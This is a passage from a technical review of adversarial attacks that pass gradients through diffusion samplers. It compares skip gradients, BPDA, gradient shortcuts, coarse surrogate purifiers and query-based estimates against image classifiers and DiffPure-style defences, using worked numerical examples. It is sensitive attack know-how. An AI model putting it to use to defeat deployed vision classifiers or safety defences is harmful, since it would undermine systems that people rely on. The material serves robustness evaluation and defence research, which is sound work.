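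Pan and colleagues report neither a gradient check nor the numerical precision they used. The steady success rates suggest that any error at 20 steps was mild, although a moderate error would not show up in an attack that keeps only the gradient's signs. Checking the states would take almost no extra computation, because the attack already stores the perturbed starting pair and the program can compare it with the pair rebuilt at the end of each backward pass.

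### Other reversible samplers

A sampler can be invertible without doubling the network calls as EDICT does. *Exact Diffusion Inversion via Bi-directional Integration Approximation* (2023) proposes a sampler, BDIA, that computes each new state from the previous two states and a single noise prediction, made at the more recent of the two. Solving the same equation for the oldest of the three states undoes the step, again with one call. An attack built on BDIA would need about as many calls as checkpointed DDIM.

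Stability is the harder problem. In *Stable and Near-Reversible Diffusion ODE Solvers for Image Editing*, Barancikova, Shmelev and Salvi (2026) compared EDICT, BDIA and several later designs on text-prompted photo editing. The exactly reversible samplers preserved backgrounds well when the edit was small, but most of them produced much worse images when the new prompt took the image far from the original's path. An attack also pushes the latent off its original path, though a tight LPIPS limit probably keeps the change closer to that of a small edit.

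Barancikova and colleagues recommend solvers that are only nearly reversible, which held up much better under large edits. In backpropagation, the states these solvers rebuild would differ from the real ones by more than rounding error, as they do with the adjoint method, though by less. The difference shrinks quickly as the steps get smaller, but an attacker who used a short chain to save time would be taking large steps.

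## What is lost when the gradient bypasses the denoising network?

Checkpointing, adjoint solvers and invertible samplers all send the gradient backwards through the denoising network at every step. Several other methods reduce computation by skipping most or all of those backward passes. Most of them still run the unmodified sampler forwards, so the image is unchanged, but the gradient they compute is no longer that sampler's derivative.

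### Four approximate derivatives

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, introduced the skip gradient for their adversarial content attack, ACA. (They are not the Chen group behind latent DiffAttack.) They take the formula that mixes an image with noise, solve it for the clean image, and differentiate with the noise $\epsilon$ held fixed:

$$z_0 = \frac{z_\tau}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}} - \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_\tau}{\bar\alpha_\tau}}\;\epsilon, \qquad \frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_\tau} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}}\,I$$

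The paper gives the constant as $1/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, where $\alpha_t$ is the cumulative product, i.e. the signal fraction $\bar\alpha_t$. At the noisiest level of Stable Diffusion, the constant is about 14.58. It equals the product of all the $a_t$, the linear path that Shen and colleagues analysed, so treating every noise prediction in a DDIM run as fixed gives the same constant.

The skip gradient holds the predicted noise fixed, which is hard to justify. Noise added to an image doesn't depend on the image, but in a sampler the network predicts the noise from $z_\tau$, so a small change to $z_\tau$ changes the prediction. The skip gradient assigns the whole change to the image, whereas a good denoiser at a high noise level would assign most of it to the noise.

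The one-step gradient keeps one network call. It differentiates the network's immediate estimate of the clean image:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_\tau - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_\tau}\,\epsilon(z_\tau,\tau)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \hat z_0}{\partial z_\tau} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}}\left(I - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_\tau}\,\frac{\partial\epsilon(z_\tau,\tau)}{\partial z_\tau}\right)$$

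This is the full gradient of a DDIM sampler that jumps to the finished image in one step. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026), a method that edits images to explain a classifier's decisions, computes its classification signal from the same estimate. Pan and colleagues warn in the AdjointDPM paper that gradients based on such estimates differ non-negligibly from the true gradient.

BPDA, short for backward pass differentiable approximation, is a technique for attacking defences. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, then replaces its derivative with a simple one on the way back, usually the identity. For a purifier $P$ with output $\hat x = P(x)$, this gives

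$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat x}$$

Two functions can have similar values and very different derivatives. This undermines the usual argument that a purifier's derivative should be close to the identity because its output is close to its input. A perfect purifier, for example, would return the same clean image after any small perturbation, so its derivative in those directions would be zero. For a diffusion purifier, BPDA's identity approximation is the same as the skip gradient because the constants from noising and denoising cancel.

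Gradient shortcuts come from *You Only Look One Step*. The method writes the finished image as the starting state minus the sum of all the sampler's updates. The starting state $z_\tau$ appears directly in two places, as the first term and as the input to the first update. It also affects every later update through the intermediate states, and the shortcut ignores that influence. What remains is the Jacobian of the noisiest step:

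$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_\tau} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_0}\,J_\tau$$

A single loop can compute the full gradient, the skip gradient or the shortcut, depending on when it records the network's graph:

```
for i, t in enumerate(timesteps):        # noisiest step first
    with set_grad_enabled(keep(i)):
        e = eps(z, t)
    z = a[t]*z + b[t]*e                  # always recorded
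```

If `keep(i)` is always true, this is ordinary backpropagation. If it is always false, the result is the skip gradient, and if it is true only for `i == 0`, the result is the shortcut. The code printed in the shortcut paper has this structure, so it keeps the linear factors of the later steps, which the formula leaves out. The gradient it returns is $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{\tau-1}}$ times the gradient in the formula, which leaves the direction unchanged but can change the length greatly.

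### Memory and network calls

The counts below are for one attack update with $N$ denoising steps and one network call per step. Classifier-free guidance doubles the calls.

| Gradient | Forward calls | Backward passes through the network | Network activations in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, with checkpointing | $2N$ | $N$ | one step |
| Skip gradient | $N$ | 0 | none |
| BPDA identity | $N$ | 0 | none |
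| Gradient shortcut | $N$ | 1 | one step |
| One-step gradient | 1 | 1 | one step |

The figure for the one-step gradient assumes that the classifier sees the estimate $\hat z_0$. An attacker who wants the loss on the finished image also has to run the rest of the sampler. All the methods need memory for the classifier and, in a latent model, the decoder.

By the earlier estimate for a patch attack on Stable Diffusion, the skip gradient needs about 6.2 GB of memory, while the shortcut and checkpointing each need about 10.3 GB. The shortcut is faster than checkpointing, however. If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, a 50-step update takes as long as 200 forward passes with checkpointing, 52 with the shortcut and 50 with the skip gradient.

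### An example with an exact answer

Suppose the clean data vary independently in two directions, with normal distributions that have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The wide direction could represent an image's overall brightness and the narrow one its fine texture. The attack starts at a signal fraction of 0.1, and the classifier's loss has a gradient of (1, 1) at the finished image.

In a direction with standard deviation $s$, the noisy state has variance $v = \bar\alpha s^2 + 1 - \bar\alpha$, which is 1 for the wide direction and 0.901 for the narrow one. The best possible noise prediction is $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,z/v$. With many small DDIM steps, the sampler rescales each direction from its noisy standard deviation $\sqrt{v}$ to its clean standard deviation $s$, so the sampler's derivative in that direction is $s/\sqrt{v}$. The one-step estimate's derivative is $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,s^2/v$.

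| Gradient | Wide direction | Narrow direction | Cosine with the full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 0.105 | 1 |
| Skip | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.78 |
| Shortcut, from the printed code | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.78 |
| One-step | 0.316 | 0.0035 | 0.996 |

A cosine of 1 means that two gradients point the same way. The skip gradient does not include the sampler's suppression of the narrow direction. The shortcut converges to the skip gradient as the number of steps grows, because the one step it differentiates becomes a tiny part of the sampling process. For a purifier in the same setting, the full gradient is (0.316, 0.033) and BPDA's is (1, 1), and the cosine between them is again 0.78.

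The one-step gradient looks nearly perfect only because there is just one narrow direction. It shrinks the component along the narrow direction 30 times too much and the component along the wide one about three times too much. An image has far more fine detail than coarse structure. With 100 narrow directions for every wide one, and a loss gradient of 1 in each, the one-step gradient's cosine falls to 0.76, compared with 0.79 for the skip gradient.

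All entries in the table are positive, so an attack that keeps only the signs, such as PGD, would make the same update with any of these gradients.

### When the network mixes directions

The signs agree because each direction in the example affects only itself. But neighbouring pixels in an image tend to be bright or dark together, so a denoiser uses each one to help predict the others.

To see the effect, let the two coordinates be neighbouring pixels. The wide direction is now both pixels brightening together, and the narrow one is one brightening while the other darkens. The standard deviations are the same as before, but the sampler's derivative is no longer diagonal:

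$$\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_\tau} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.55 & 0.45 \\ 0.45 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the loss gradient at the finished image is (1, −0.5), so brightening the first pixel and darkening the second would raise the classifier's loss. The full gradient at the starting state is (0.33, 0.17). Both entries are positive because the sampler reduces any difference between neighbouring pixels, so the best way to brighten the first pixel is to brighten both. The skip gradient is (3.16, −1.58), which has the wrong sign for the second pixel. A small signed update based on it raises the loss less than a third as much as one based on the full gradient. The one-step gradient, (0.082, 0.076), has the correct sign for both pixels.

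When the data are normally distributed, a small enough step along the skip gradient, before taking signs, always raises the loss, because the sampler's derivative is a symmetric matrix that stretches or shrinks directions but never reverses them. A real sampler's derivative is a product of many different Jacobians and need not have this property, so even a very small step along the skip gradient can lower the loss.

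### What ACA achieved with the skip gradient

ACA starts with a photograph and a caption that another model generates. It converts the photograph to noise with DDIM inversion, then tunes the empty-prompt embedding at each step so that denoising with the usual guidance scale of 7.5 recovers the photograph. The attack perturbs the noisiest latent by at most 0.1 per entry and runs all 50 denoising steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its loss rewards misclassification and lightly penalizes squared distance from the original.

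Chen, Li and colleagues adopted the skip gradient because they ran out of memory when recording the graph of the whole sampler. Their attack updates the latent ten times. Each update divides the gradient by its total size, adds the result to a running sum, and moves every entry of the latent by 0.04 according to the sum's sign. The division cancels the constant 14.58, so any other positive constant would have produced the same images.

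They tested 1,000 ImageNet pictures with four surrogate classifiers:

| Surrogate | Success on the surrogate (%) | ACA's average on nine other classifiers (%) | Best earlier attack on those nine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileViT | 89.8 | 56.9 | 40.9 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 93.1 | 54.4 | 40.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 88.3 | 59.5 | 41.9 |
| ViT-B | 87.7 | 58.7 | 36.2 |

Without an attack, the classifiers got about 7% of the pictures wrong. The attack's transfer results were the strongest among the unrestricted attacks in the 2023 comparison. But the earlier attacks mostly changed colours, textures or shapes without a diffusion model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient. The paper's ablation tests momentum and the handling of out-of-range pixel values, but not a full gradient or a random perturbation of the same size.

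A random perturbation would have been a useful control, because ACA alters pictures heavily. In *SCA*, which presents a later attack, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured an average LPIPS of 0.597 between ACA's images and the originals, the worst of the ten attacks they compared. Chen, Li and colleagues evaluated ACA with quality scores computed only from the finished picture, and its images scored better than the untouched photographs. These scores can't detect when the picture no longer shows the same thing as the original, which they admit sometimes happens.

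Still, the skip gradient must carry information about the surrogate. ResNet-50 misclassified 88.3% of the images that ACA made against it, but only 60% to 63% of those made against the other three surrogates. If heavy alteration alone caused the errors, these rates should have been about equal.

The attack was still slow without the backward passes. One image took about 125 seconds on an A100, slightly more than half of it for the attack and the rest for preparing the latent. Ten updates of 50 guided steps still require 1,000 forward calls, two per step.

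Later work reports mixed experience with the same approximation:

- SCA uses a different sampler with 10 to 20 steps, and Pan, Chen and colleagues found the skip gradient far weaker there than an estimate from random trial runs.
- *SONIC* (2025), which fills in missing parts of images, treats the difference between the starting noise and the finished image as a constant, so its derivative is the identity. Direct optimisation with this gradient was unstable until the researchers optimised the noise by spatial frequency.
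- Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, replace the derivative of a video sampler with a tuned constant. They search the starting noise, about a million numbers in their driving model, for plausible futures in which a car or robot fails. Their method detected 94% of the actions that could lead to such outcomes, up from 54%. To keep the videos plausible, they had to add penalties on the noise's length, its local correlations and its frequency spectrum.

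### The gradient-shortcut experiment

*You Only Look One Step* compares an approximate gradient with two methods that backpropagate through the whole chain. The researchers generated 100 images for each of 13 random ImageNet classes, at 128 by 128 pixels, and discarded those that a ResNet-50 classifier already got wrong, which left 1,179. They then used the classifier's gradients to perturb the starting noise of each image and make the classifier fail. The sampler took 30 steps. Each attack made 30 gradient-descent updates with a learning rate of 0.1 and clipped every entry of the perturbation to between −0.1 and 0.1.

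| Measure | Gradient shortcut | AdjointDPM | DOODL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success (%) | 96.32 | 52.54 | 51.61 |
| LPIPS | 0.023 | 0.098 | 0.084 |
| FID | 58.2 | 85.3 | 70.4 |

The shortcut nearly doubled the success rate and changed the images much less. Its FID was also better, but the table doesn't include the FID of the images before the attack, so we can't tell how much of each score the attack caused.

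The paper reports no running time for the attack itself. In a separate measurement on a pixel-space model, a single gradient took 1.62 seconds with the shortcut, 18.73 with AdjointDPM and 29.96 with DOODL. Memory use was 6.1, 9.4 and 11.3 GB, respectively. Fewer network calls account for only part of the difference in time. An adjoint solve with the same number of Euler steps should take at most about four times as long as the shortcut (6.5 seconds), and checkpointed DDIM should take about as long as the adjoint solve. The rest of the difference probably comes from the solver or the implementation.

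The researchers also offer a proof that the shortcut's error is bounded, but it relies on a false assumption. The proof treats the sampler as a round of parallel updates to all the states, and assumes that each round brings any two sequences of states closer together. But each round copies the starting noise unchanged, so a difference in that noise never shrinks. The error can be large. In the example with two independent directions, the formula gives (1, 1), while the full gradient is (1, 0.105).

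### How a rougher gradient can win

The full gradient is, by definition, the direction in which a small change to the starting noise raises the loss fastest. An attack that follows a worse direction can still do better in a test like this one, for several reasons.

One possible explanation is step size. Plain gradient descent moves by the learning rate times the gradient, so a longer gradient produces a longer step. In the example with two independent directions, at the same small learning rate, a step along the skip gradient raises the loss about 3.5 times as much as a step along the full gradient, even though its direction is worse. If the attack used the loop printed in the paper and the original DDPM noise schedule, the linear factors would have made the shortcut's gradient roughly 100 times longer than the formula implies. The shortcut could then have reached the limit of 0.1 within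 a few updates, while the other methods were still moving slowly towards it.

The paper's other tasks give some support for this. They use Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its recent size and so removes most of the advantage of a larger gradient. On the task of raising an aesthetic score, the shortcut reached 9.13, against 9.02 for DOODL and 8.96 for AdjointDPM. Its advantage was clearer in matching the style of a reference image, with a style loss of 268 against 357 and 397, although DOODL's images fitted the text prompt slightly better. The tasks and losses differ, so the smaller gaps are only suggestive.

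Conditioning could explain both the rest and the low LPIPS. If a sampler shrinks a narrow direction, an attack with the full gradient shrinks it twice, once when the gradient passes back through the sampler and again when the perturbation passes forward. A narrow direction with a derivative of 0.105 therefore has a weight of 0.105 squared, or 0.011, in the finished image. The skip gradient omits the shrinking on the backward pass.

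In the version of the example with 100 narrow directions, the skip gradient raises the loss only 79% as much as the full gradient when both perturb the starting noise by the same amount, but 3.8 times as much when both change the finished image by the same amount. The skip-gradient attack then resembles an ordinary pixel attack, making many faint changes to fine detail that exploit the classifier's weaknesses. ResNet-50 had no special defence against such changes. The calculation uses squared distance instead of LPIPS, but it shows that the full gradient can be the worse choice for an attacker who wants to limit visible change.

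The number of updates may also matter. The table shows how much progress each method makes in 30 updates and gives no results for longer runs. AdjointDPM and DOODL might have caught up if they had run for 200 updates or used a larger learning rate.

AdjointDPM differentiates a continuous equation and DOODL differentiates a different sampler, so neither baseline computes the full sampler gradient that the shortcut approximates. Backpropagating through DDIM with checkpointing would have given the correct gradient. In the original test of AdjointDPM, success ranged from 45% to 76% across the five classes that Pan and colleagues list, so comparing these results with figures from other papers would require the same classes.

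The researchers attribute the result to gradients exploding over the long chain of sampling steps. Their evidence is a plot from a fine-tuning experiment, in which the gradient with respect to the network's weights grows sharply with the number of steps. Each step adds to the gradient of those shared weights, so it can grow even if the gradient with respect to the starting noise doesn't. *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), which introduced DRTune, also found that blocking the gradient at the network's input reduced the explosion and sped up convergence, but this was also in fine-tuning.

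In another fine-tuning setting, by contrast, including more of the network's derivative helped, though most of the benefit came from a few denoising steps. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) trains a video generator by backpropagating through only the last few steps. Going from one step to four raised its overall score from 53.16 to 55.38 and its peak memory from 56 to 75 GB. The score gains shrank with each added step, and the last gain was close to the variation between runs.

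The 96% success rate is good evidence that a shortcut gradient is enough to fool an undefended classifier whose gradients the attacker can compute. The 52% rate is much weaker evidence about what a full gradient can do. A fairer test would run checkpointed DDIM on the same 1,179 images, tune the learning rate separately for each method, and compare success at equal LPIPS. Repeating the test with signed updates would remove the effect of gradient length and show how much the direction matters.

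## What changes when the attack differentiates through fewer steps, or none?

The approximations in the last section mostly keep all of the sampler's steps and drop part of the derivative. An attacker can also use fewer steps, and the gradient may then be exact for the shorter sampler. That is enough if the attacker uses diffusion only to generate an image, because the classifier receives just the finished image. But a purification defence runs all of its own steps on every input, so a perturbation found with 10 steps may have to work against a defence that uses 100.

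### Starting from a lightly noised image

Latent DiffAttack perturbs a latent that is still far from pure noise and backpropagates through the five denoising steps that turn it back into an image. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) copies this method's inversion for its own attack. The inversion takes the photograph through only the five least noisy steps of a 20-step DDIM schedule, then tunes the empty-prompt embedding so that denoising recovers the photograph.

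Differentiating through these five steps needs less than a third of the memory of a 20-step chain, by the earlier patch-attack estimate. The gradient is still exact because the attack runs only those five steps and skips the noisier ones entirely. If the attack instead ran 20 steps and recorded only the last five, the loss would have no recorded path back to the starting latent, so the attacker would get no gradient with respect to that latent.

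Starting from a lightly noised latent limits how much the attack can change the picture. Suppose only two pictures are possible, and every entry of the latent is +1 or −1 in the first and has the opposite sign in the second. An accurate sampler ends at whichever picture the starting state resembles more. When the attacker adds noise to the first picture, that picture's weight in the starting state is $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, and the noise nearly averages out over thousands of entries. A perturbation of at most 0.1 per entry, the limit in ACA, can therefore switch the pictures only if this weight is below about 0.1. On Stable Diffusion's schedule, the weight is 0.07 at the noisiest level but more than 0.8 a quarter of the way up, where the five-step attack starts.

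Losing this freedom doesn't seem to reduce attack success much. Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested both attacks on eleven classifiers, using the other models as surrogates and averaging the results. Average accuracy fell from 89.4% on clean images to 39.4% under latent DiffAttack and 38.6% under ACA, which starts from the noisiest latent and uses the skip gradient. The attacks differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of depth, but an attack clearly doesn't need to start from the noisiest latent to transfer.

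### Differentiating a coarser purifier

A purification defence fixes the starting noise level, so the attacker can't begin lower down. But the attacker can cover the same range of noise in larger steps. Lee and Kim call this a surrogate process. DiffPure's CIFAR-10 sampler takes 100 steps, from noise level 100 down to 0. A 10-step surrogate visits levels 100, 90, 80 and so on, with the same network:

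```
for k = 1, ..., K:                        # attack updates
    g = 0
    for m = 1, ..., M:                    # EOT samples
        z = add_noise(x_adv, level=100)
        for t = 100, 90, ..., 10:
            z = step(z, from=t, to=t-10)  # recorded
        g = g + gradient of loss(classifier(z)) at x_adv
    x_adv = PGD_update(x_adv, g)

# the test runs the defender's sampler
z = add_noise(x_adv, level=100)
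for t = 100, 99, ..., 1:
    z = step(z, from=t, to=t-1)
label = classifier(z)
```

The gradient is exact for the 10-step purifier and approximate for the 100-step one. For one EOT sample, the network calls are:

| Gradient | Forward calls | Backward passes | Steps' activations in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, checkpointed | 200 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 steps, ordinary backpropagation | 10 | 10 | 10 |
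| 10 steps, checkpointed | 20 | 10 | 1 |

Lee and Kim introduced the surrogate to save memory, and 20 steps was the most that fit on their 40 GB card. Checkpointing the full sampler takes less memory than that, so the surrogate's remaining advantage is speed. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, the 10-step gradient needs about a thirteenth as much computation as the checkpointed 100-step gradient.

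The same idea works for purifiers with several rounds. GDMP noises and denoises each CIFAR-10 image four times, with 36 denoising steps per round. Lee and Kim kept the four rounds but used six steps in each, which cut the network calls from 144 to 24.

How far the two gradients differ is easy to calculate for normally distributed data. Take the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 in two independent directions, and a deterministic DDIM purifier at DiffPure's noise level. The purifier's derivatives are:

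| Denoising steps | Wide direction | Narrow direction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.278 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.242 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.194 |

If the loss gradient at the purified image is (1, 1), the 10-step gradient is about 2 degrees away from the 100-step one, the 4-step gradient is about 5 degrees away, and the gradient from BPDA's identity approximation is 29 degrees away. This example favors the surrogate because, with normally distributed data, the network's derivative is the same at every state. With real images, the coarse and fine samplers pass through different states, where the derivatives can differ.

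DiffPure also draws one noise vector per step, so an attacker can't simply reuse the noise from a 10-step run in a 100-step run, or the reverse. EOT averages over the noise anyway, and Lee and Kim suggest that fewer steps may make the randomness easier to handle.

Perturbations found this way transfer to the real defence, though the attack on DiffPure weakened as the surrogate became coarser. When Lee and Kim attacked a DDPM purifier with DDIM gradients, or the reverse, the attack succeeded about 2 to 3 percentage points less often than with the matching sampler.

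### Coarse gradients at fine states

A correct surrogate uses the coarse sampler for both the forward and backward passes. Kassis and colleagues inspected DiffHammer's code and report that it instead runs the fine sampler forward, stores its states, and backpropagates as if coarse steps had connected them.

Let $K_t(z)$ be the Jacobian of a ten-level step from level $t$, evaluated at state $z$. Write $\tilde z_t$ for the coarse sampler's states and $z_t$ for the fine sampler's. In the 100-step case, the correct surrogate gradient and the mismatched one are

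$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde z_0}\,K_{10}(\tilde z_{10})\,K_{20}(\tilde z_{20})\cdots K_{100}(\tilde z_{100}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_0}\,K_{10}(z_{10})\,K_{20}(z_{20})\cdots K_{100}(z_{100})$$

Kassis and colleagues describe the second product as a hybrid of checkpointing and BPDA. It is not the gradient of either sampler, and it saves less time because the program still runs all 100 fine steps forwards.

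The one-dimensional equation from the adjoint section, $dx/dt = -x^3$, gives an idea of the size of the error. The derivative is 0.154 through ten fine steps of 0.1 and 0.106 through five coarse steps of 0.2, so the surrogate gradient is 31% too small. Evaluating the coarse derivatives at the fine states gives a product of 0.094, which is a further 11% smaller.

Kassis and colleagues measured a far larger effect on a CIFAR-10 image. With DiffHammer's settings, where each coarse step is twice as long as a fine one, the mismatched gradient had a relative error of about 100% compared with a correct surrogate gradient. Some of this error may come from random noise. They say that both versions shared the same noise in their tests of other faults, but they don't say so for this one. Gradients from different noise draws can differ a lot even when both are correct, and averaging the error over ten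 repetitions doesn't remove that difference. The fault is real, but comparing gradients averaged over many runs would better show how much harm it does.

DiffHammer became much stronger when Kassis and colleagues rebuilt it with full gradients. Their version removed both the coarse steps and the mismatch, so we can't tell from the improvement which of the two had weakened the attack.

### Samplers built for few steps

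DDIM's straight-line steps become inaccurate when they are long. Higher-order solvers also use the previous step's prediction to estimate how the path bends. SCA uses one of these solvers, DPM-Solver++, to sample in 10 to 20 steps.

To keep the result close to the photograph, SCA first adds independent noise to it at every level. It then works out which noise term each denoising step would need to get from one of these noisy copies to the next:

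$$\xi_t = \frac{z_{t-1} - \mu_t(z_t, z_{t+1})}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the solver's prediction and $\sigma_t$ is the size of the step's noise. Replaying these terms reproduces the photograph, and the attack holds them fixed while it perturbs only the noisiest latent. The fixed terms keep the image close to the photograph at every step. SCA's images had an average LPIPS of 0.136, less than a quarter of ACA's, although both attacks have the same limit on the perturbation.

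Pan and colleagues, who developed SCA, still ran out of memory when they tried to differentiate this short sampler. They estimate the gradient from trial runs instead. Each trial shifts the starting latent in a random direction $u_n$ and runs the sampler $D$ again:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_\tau} \approx \frac{1}{Nh}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_0}\cdot\left[D(z_\tau + h u_n) - D(z_\tau)\right]\right) u_n$$

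The estimate approaches the short sampler's full gradient as the number of trials $N$ grows and the shift $h$ shrinks. For a latent with $d$ numbers, its cosine similarity with the full gradient is typically about $\sqrt{N/(N+d)}$. With 100 trials and a latent of 16,384 numbers, this similarity is only 0.08.

In the ablation with ViT-B as the surrogate, replacing the skip gradient with the estimate raised the attack success rate from 59.6% to 89.0% on the surrogate and from 23.5% to 56.7% on average across four other classifiers. The listed settings don't include $N$. The reported time of about 10 seconds per image allows few trial runs, since at ACA's speed on the same type of GPU, ten updates with a single 10-step run each would already take about 13 seconds.

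Checkpointing would have been a better way to save memory. A checkpointed gradient takes about as much computation as four forward runs of the sampler. For the gradient estimate, the same computation covers only one unperturbed run and three perturbed runs.

Averaged over the nine classifiers other than the surrogate, the success rates of SCA and ACA are within 0.6 points of each other for every surrogate. The paper reports a lead of 3 to 4 points for SCA in transfer because its averages include the surrogate for SCA but not for ACA. SCA needs far fewer steps, though, and changes the image much less visibly.

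Distilled generators shorten the chain further. They are new networks trained to produce in one to four steps what the original sampler produces in dozens. Ordinary backpropagation through a one-step generator gives its full gradient with the activation memory of a single step. An attacker who only wants an image can use the output if it looks good enough. Against a purifier that runs the original sampler, a distilled network is a riskier substitute than a coarse version of the same sampler, because its weights are different and its derivative can differ even when its images are similar.

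### A classifier signal at every step

The remaining methods never backpropagate through the chain. They adapt classifier guidance, a technique from ordinary image generation in which a classifier's gradient steers each denoising step towards a chosen class. Dai, Liang and Xiao's AdvDiff made this an attack by steering towards a wrong class. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, use the same idea. After each denoising step for the true class, they move the state towards a target label $y'$:

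$$z_{t-1} \leftarrow z_{t-1} + s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{z_{t-1}} \log p(y' \mid z_{t-1})$$

The strength $s$ is 0.3. This derivative passes through the classifier only, so the program needs no computation graph for the denoising network. It is the exact gradient of the classifier's score on a partly denoised image, but it does not account for the later steps. In the example with two independent directions, a small change along the narrow one at a signal fraction of 0.1 shrinks to about a tenth of its size by the end, while 58% of a change made at 0.98 remains.

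ScoreAdv partly makes up for this by repeating the whole process three times. After each round, it adds the classifier's gradient at the finished image to the starting noise. This update treats the sampler's derivative as a constant, as the skip gradient does.

An attack that avoids backpropagation can still require a lot of computation. ScoreAdv runs 1,000 denoising steps per round with two network calls per step, which adds up to 6,000 forward calls per image over three rounds. A checkpointed attack that makes 20 updates through a 20-step sampler needs 800 forward calls and 400 backward passes.

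In Huang and Tang's tests with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ScoreAdv fooled ResNet-50 on 97.6% of images and nine other classifiers on 51.2% on average. Latent DiffAttack fooled ResNet-50 on 87.0% and the other nine on 45.6%, and its changes to the images were slightly more visible. AdvDiff, an earlier guidance method, averaged 49.7% on the other nine, so it already had most of ScoreAdv's advantage over latent DiffAttack on those classifiers.

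An attacker who keeps these images has nothing more to check, since ScoreAdv returns only those that fool the classifier. But a defender may still purify them. Huang and Tang passed finished images through DiffPure, which none of the attacks had taken into account:

| Attack | Loss of success after DiffPure (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| ScoreAdv | 18.7 |
| AdvDiff | 20.4 |
| Latent DiffAttack | 34.1 |
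| PGD | 51.2 |

They credit the alternation of denoising and perturbation, which is plausible because the later denoising steps have already removed much of what a purifier would remove. This doesn't show that guidance is the best way to attack a purifier, since an attacker who knows about the defence can differentiate through it.

*TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and colleagues, 2025) injects the classifier's signal at 3 to 20 steps of a sampler that runs for 50 or 100, though the paper advertises the 3 to 20 as its number of sampling steps. The attack places the injections around the point where the noisy state begins to settle into a particular image. At each injection, it makes several signed gradient updates to the current state, then uses masks to limit where they apply in each colour channel.

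With a gender classifier, a single injection succeeded on 37.8% of portraits, three on 77.8% and five on 99.6%. Spreading the signal over several steps helped, even though the single injection had twice the pixel budget.

The ImageNet results are harder to interpret. Images made with GoogLeNet's gradients fooled GoogLeNet 50.0% of the time, ResNet 58.4% and ShuffleNet 90.4%. Images made with any of the other three surrogates fooled GoogLeNet more often than those made with its own gradients. Roy and colleagues think the masks preserve features that the source classifier relies on. Alternatively, noising and denoising might damage the images enough to confuse weaker classifiers without any attack. Running the same process with no classifier signal would test this.

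The attack by Chen, Cheng and colleagues doesn't even need the classifier's gradient. It sees only the target's output probabilities. After each of the last five denoising steps, it decodes slightly altered copies of the latent, sends them to the target, and estimates a direction from the changes in score. In the version that did best without extra guidance, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{qh}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\left[S(z + h u_k) - S(z)\right] u_k$$

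where $S$ is the log-probability of the most likely wrong class. SCA's estimate has a similar form, but each of its trials runs the whole sampler. Here a trial passes only through the decoder and the target, so the denoising itself takes just 10 network calls.

The attack reduced average accuracy on the eleven classifiers to 21.3% with at most 360 queries per image, and to 12.1% with 720. The best transfer attack reduced it to 17.7% and had a worse FID (72.0 against 59.6). The transfer attacks had no access to the target's probabilities, so this comparison mostly shows how much that access helps.

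Chen, Cheng and colleagues also tried steering the denoising with a prompt for the class that the target classifier currently ranks second. Combined with 720 queries, this reduced average accuracy to 6.1% but worsened FID to 67.4. On its own, prompt steering left ResNet-50 with 85.2% accuracy, so the queries account for most of the drop.

Each search stops as soon as the decoded latent fools the target, but the remaining denoising steps can undo that success. They can't undo the last search, because it acts on the finished latent. Some of the attack's strength may therefore come from this last search, which is an ordinary query attack that doesn't involve the sampler.

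## How much weaker do approximate gradients make an attack on a purification defence?

Gradient methods are easier to compare on a purification defence than in attacks that use diffusion only to make images, because every attacker faces the same defence and the same limit on pixel changes. If two attacks differ only in how they compute the gradient, the difference in robust accuracy measures how much the approximation weakens the attack.

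Published comparisons rarely isolate the effect of the gradients, because they also differ in the attack algorithm, the test images and the number of purification runs used to decide whether an attack has succeeded. Each of these can shift robust accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Most comparisons do share a target, DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with 100 denoising steps, and a perturbation limit of 8 levels per pixel.

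### The adjoint gradient and the 2023 re-evaluation

In 2022, Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, using adjoint gradients. DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64% with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. According to Kang and colleagues, the best purification defences without diffusion reached about 65%.

Lee and Kim repeated the test in 2023 with PGD, using 200 updates, 20 EOT samples and 512 images. Robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from a 20-step surrogate process. The surrogate gradients are also approximate, so the adjoint method probably weakened the attack by at least 27.5 percentage points.

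They also attacked a deterministic version of DiffPure with only ten denoising steps, for which the full gradient fits in memory. Robust accuracy was 70.47% when the attack used the adjoint gradient and 35.96% when it used the full gradient. The attack algorithm and the defence were the same in both tests, so this is probably the clearest measurement of how much the adjoint method weakens an attack.

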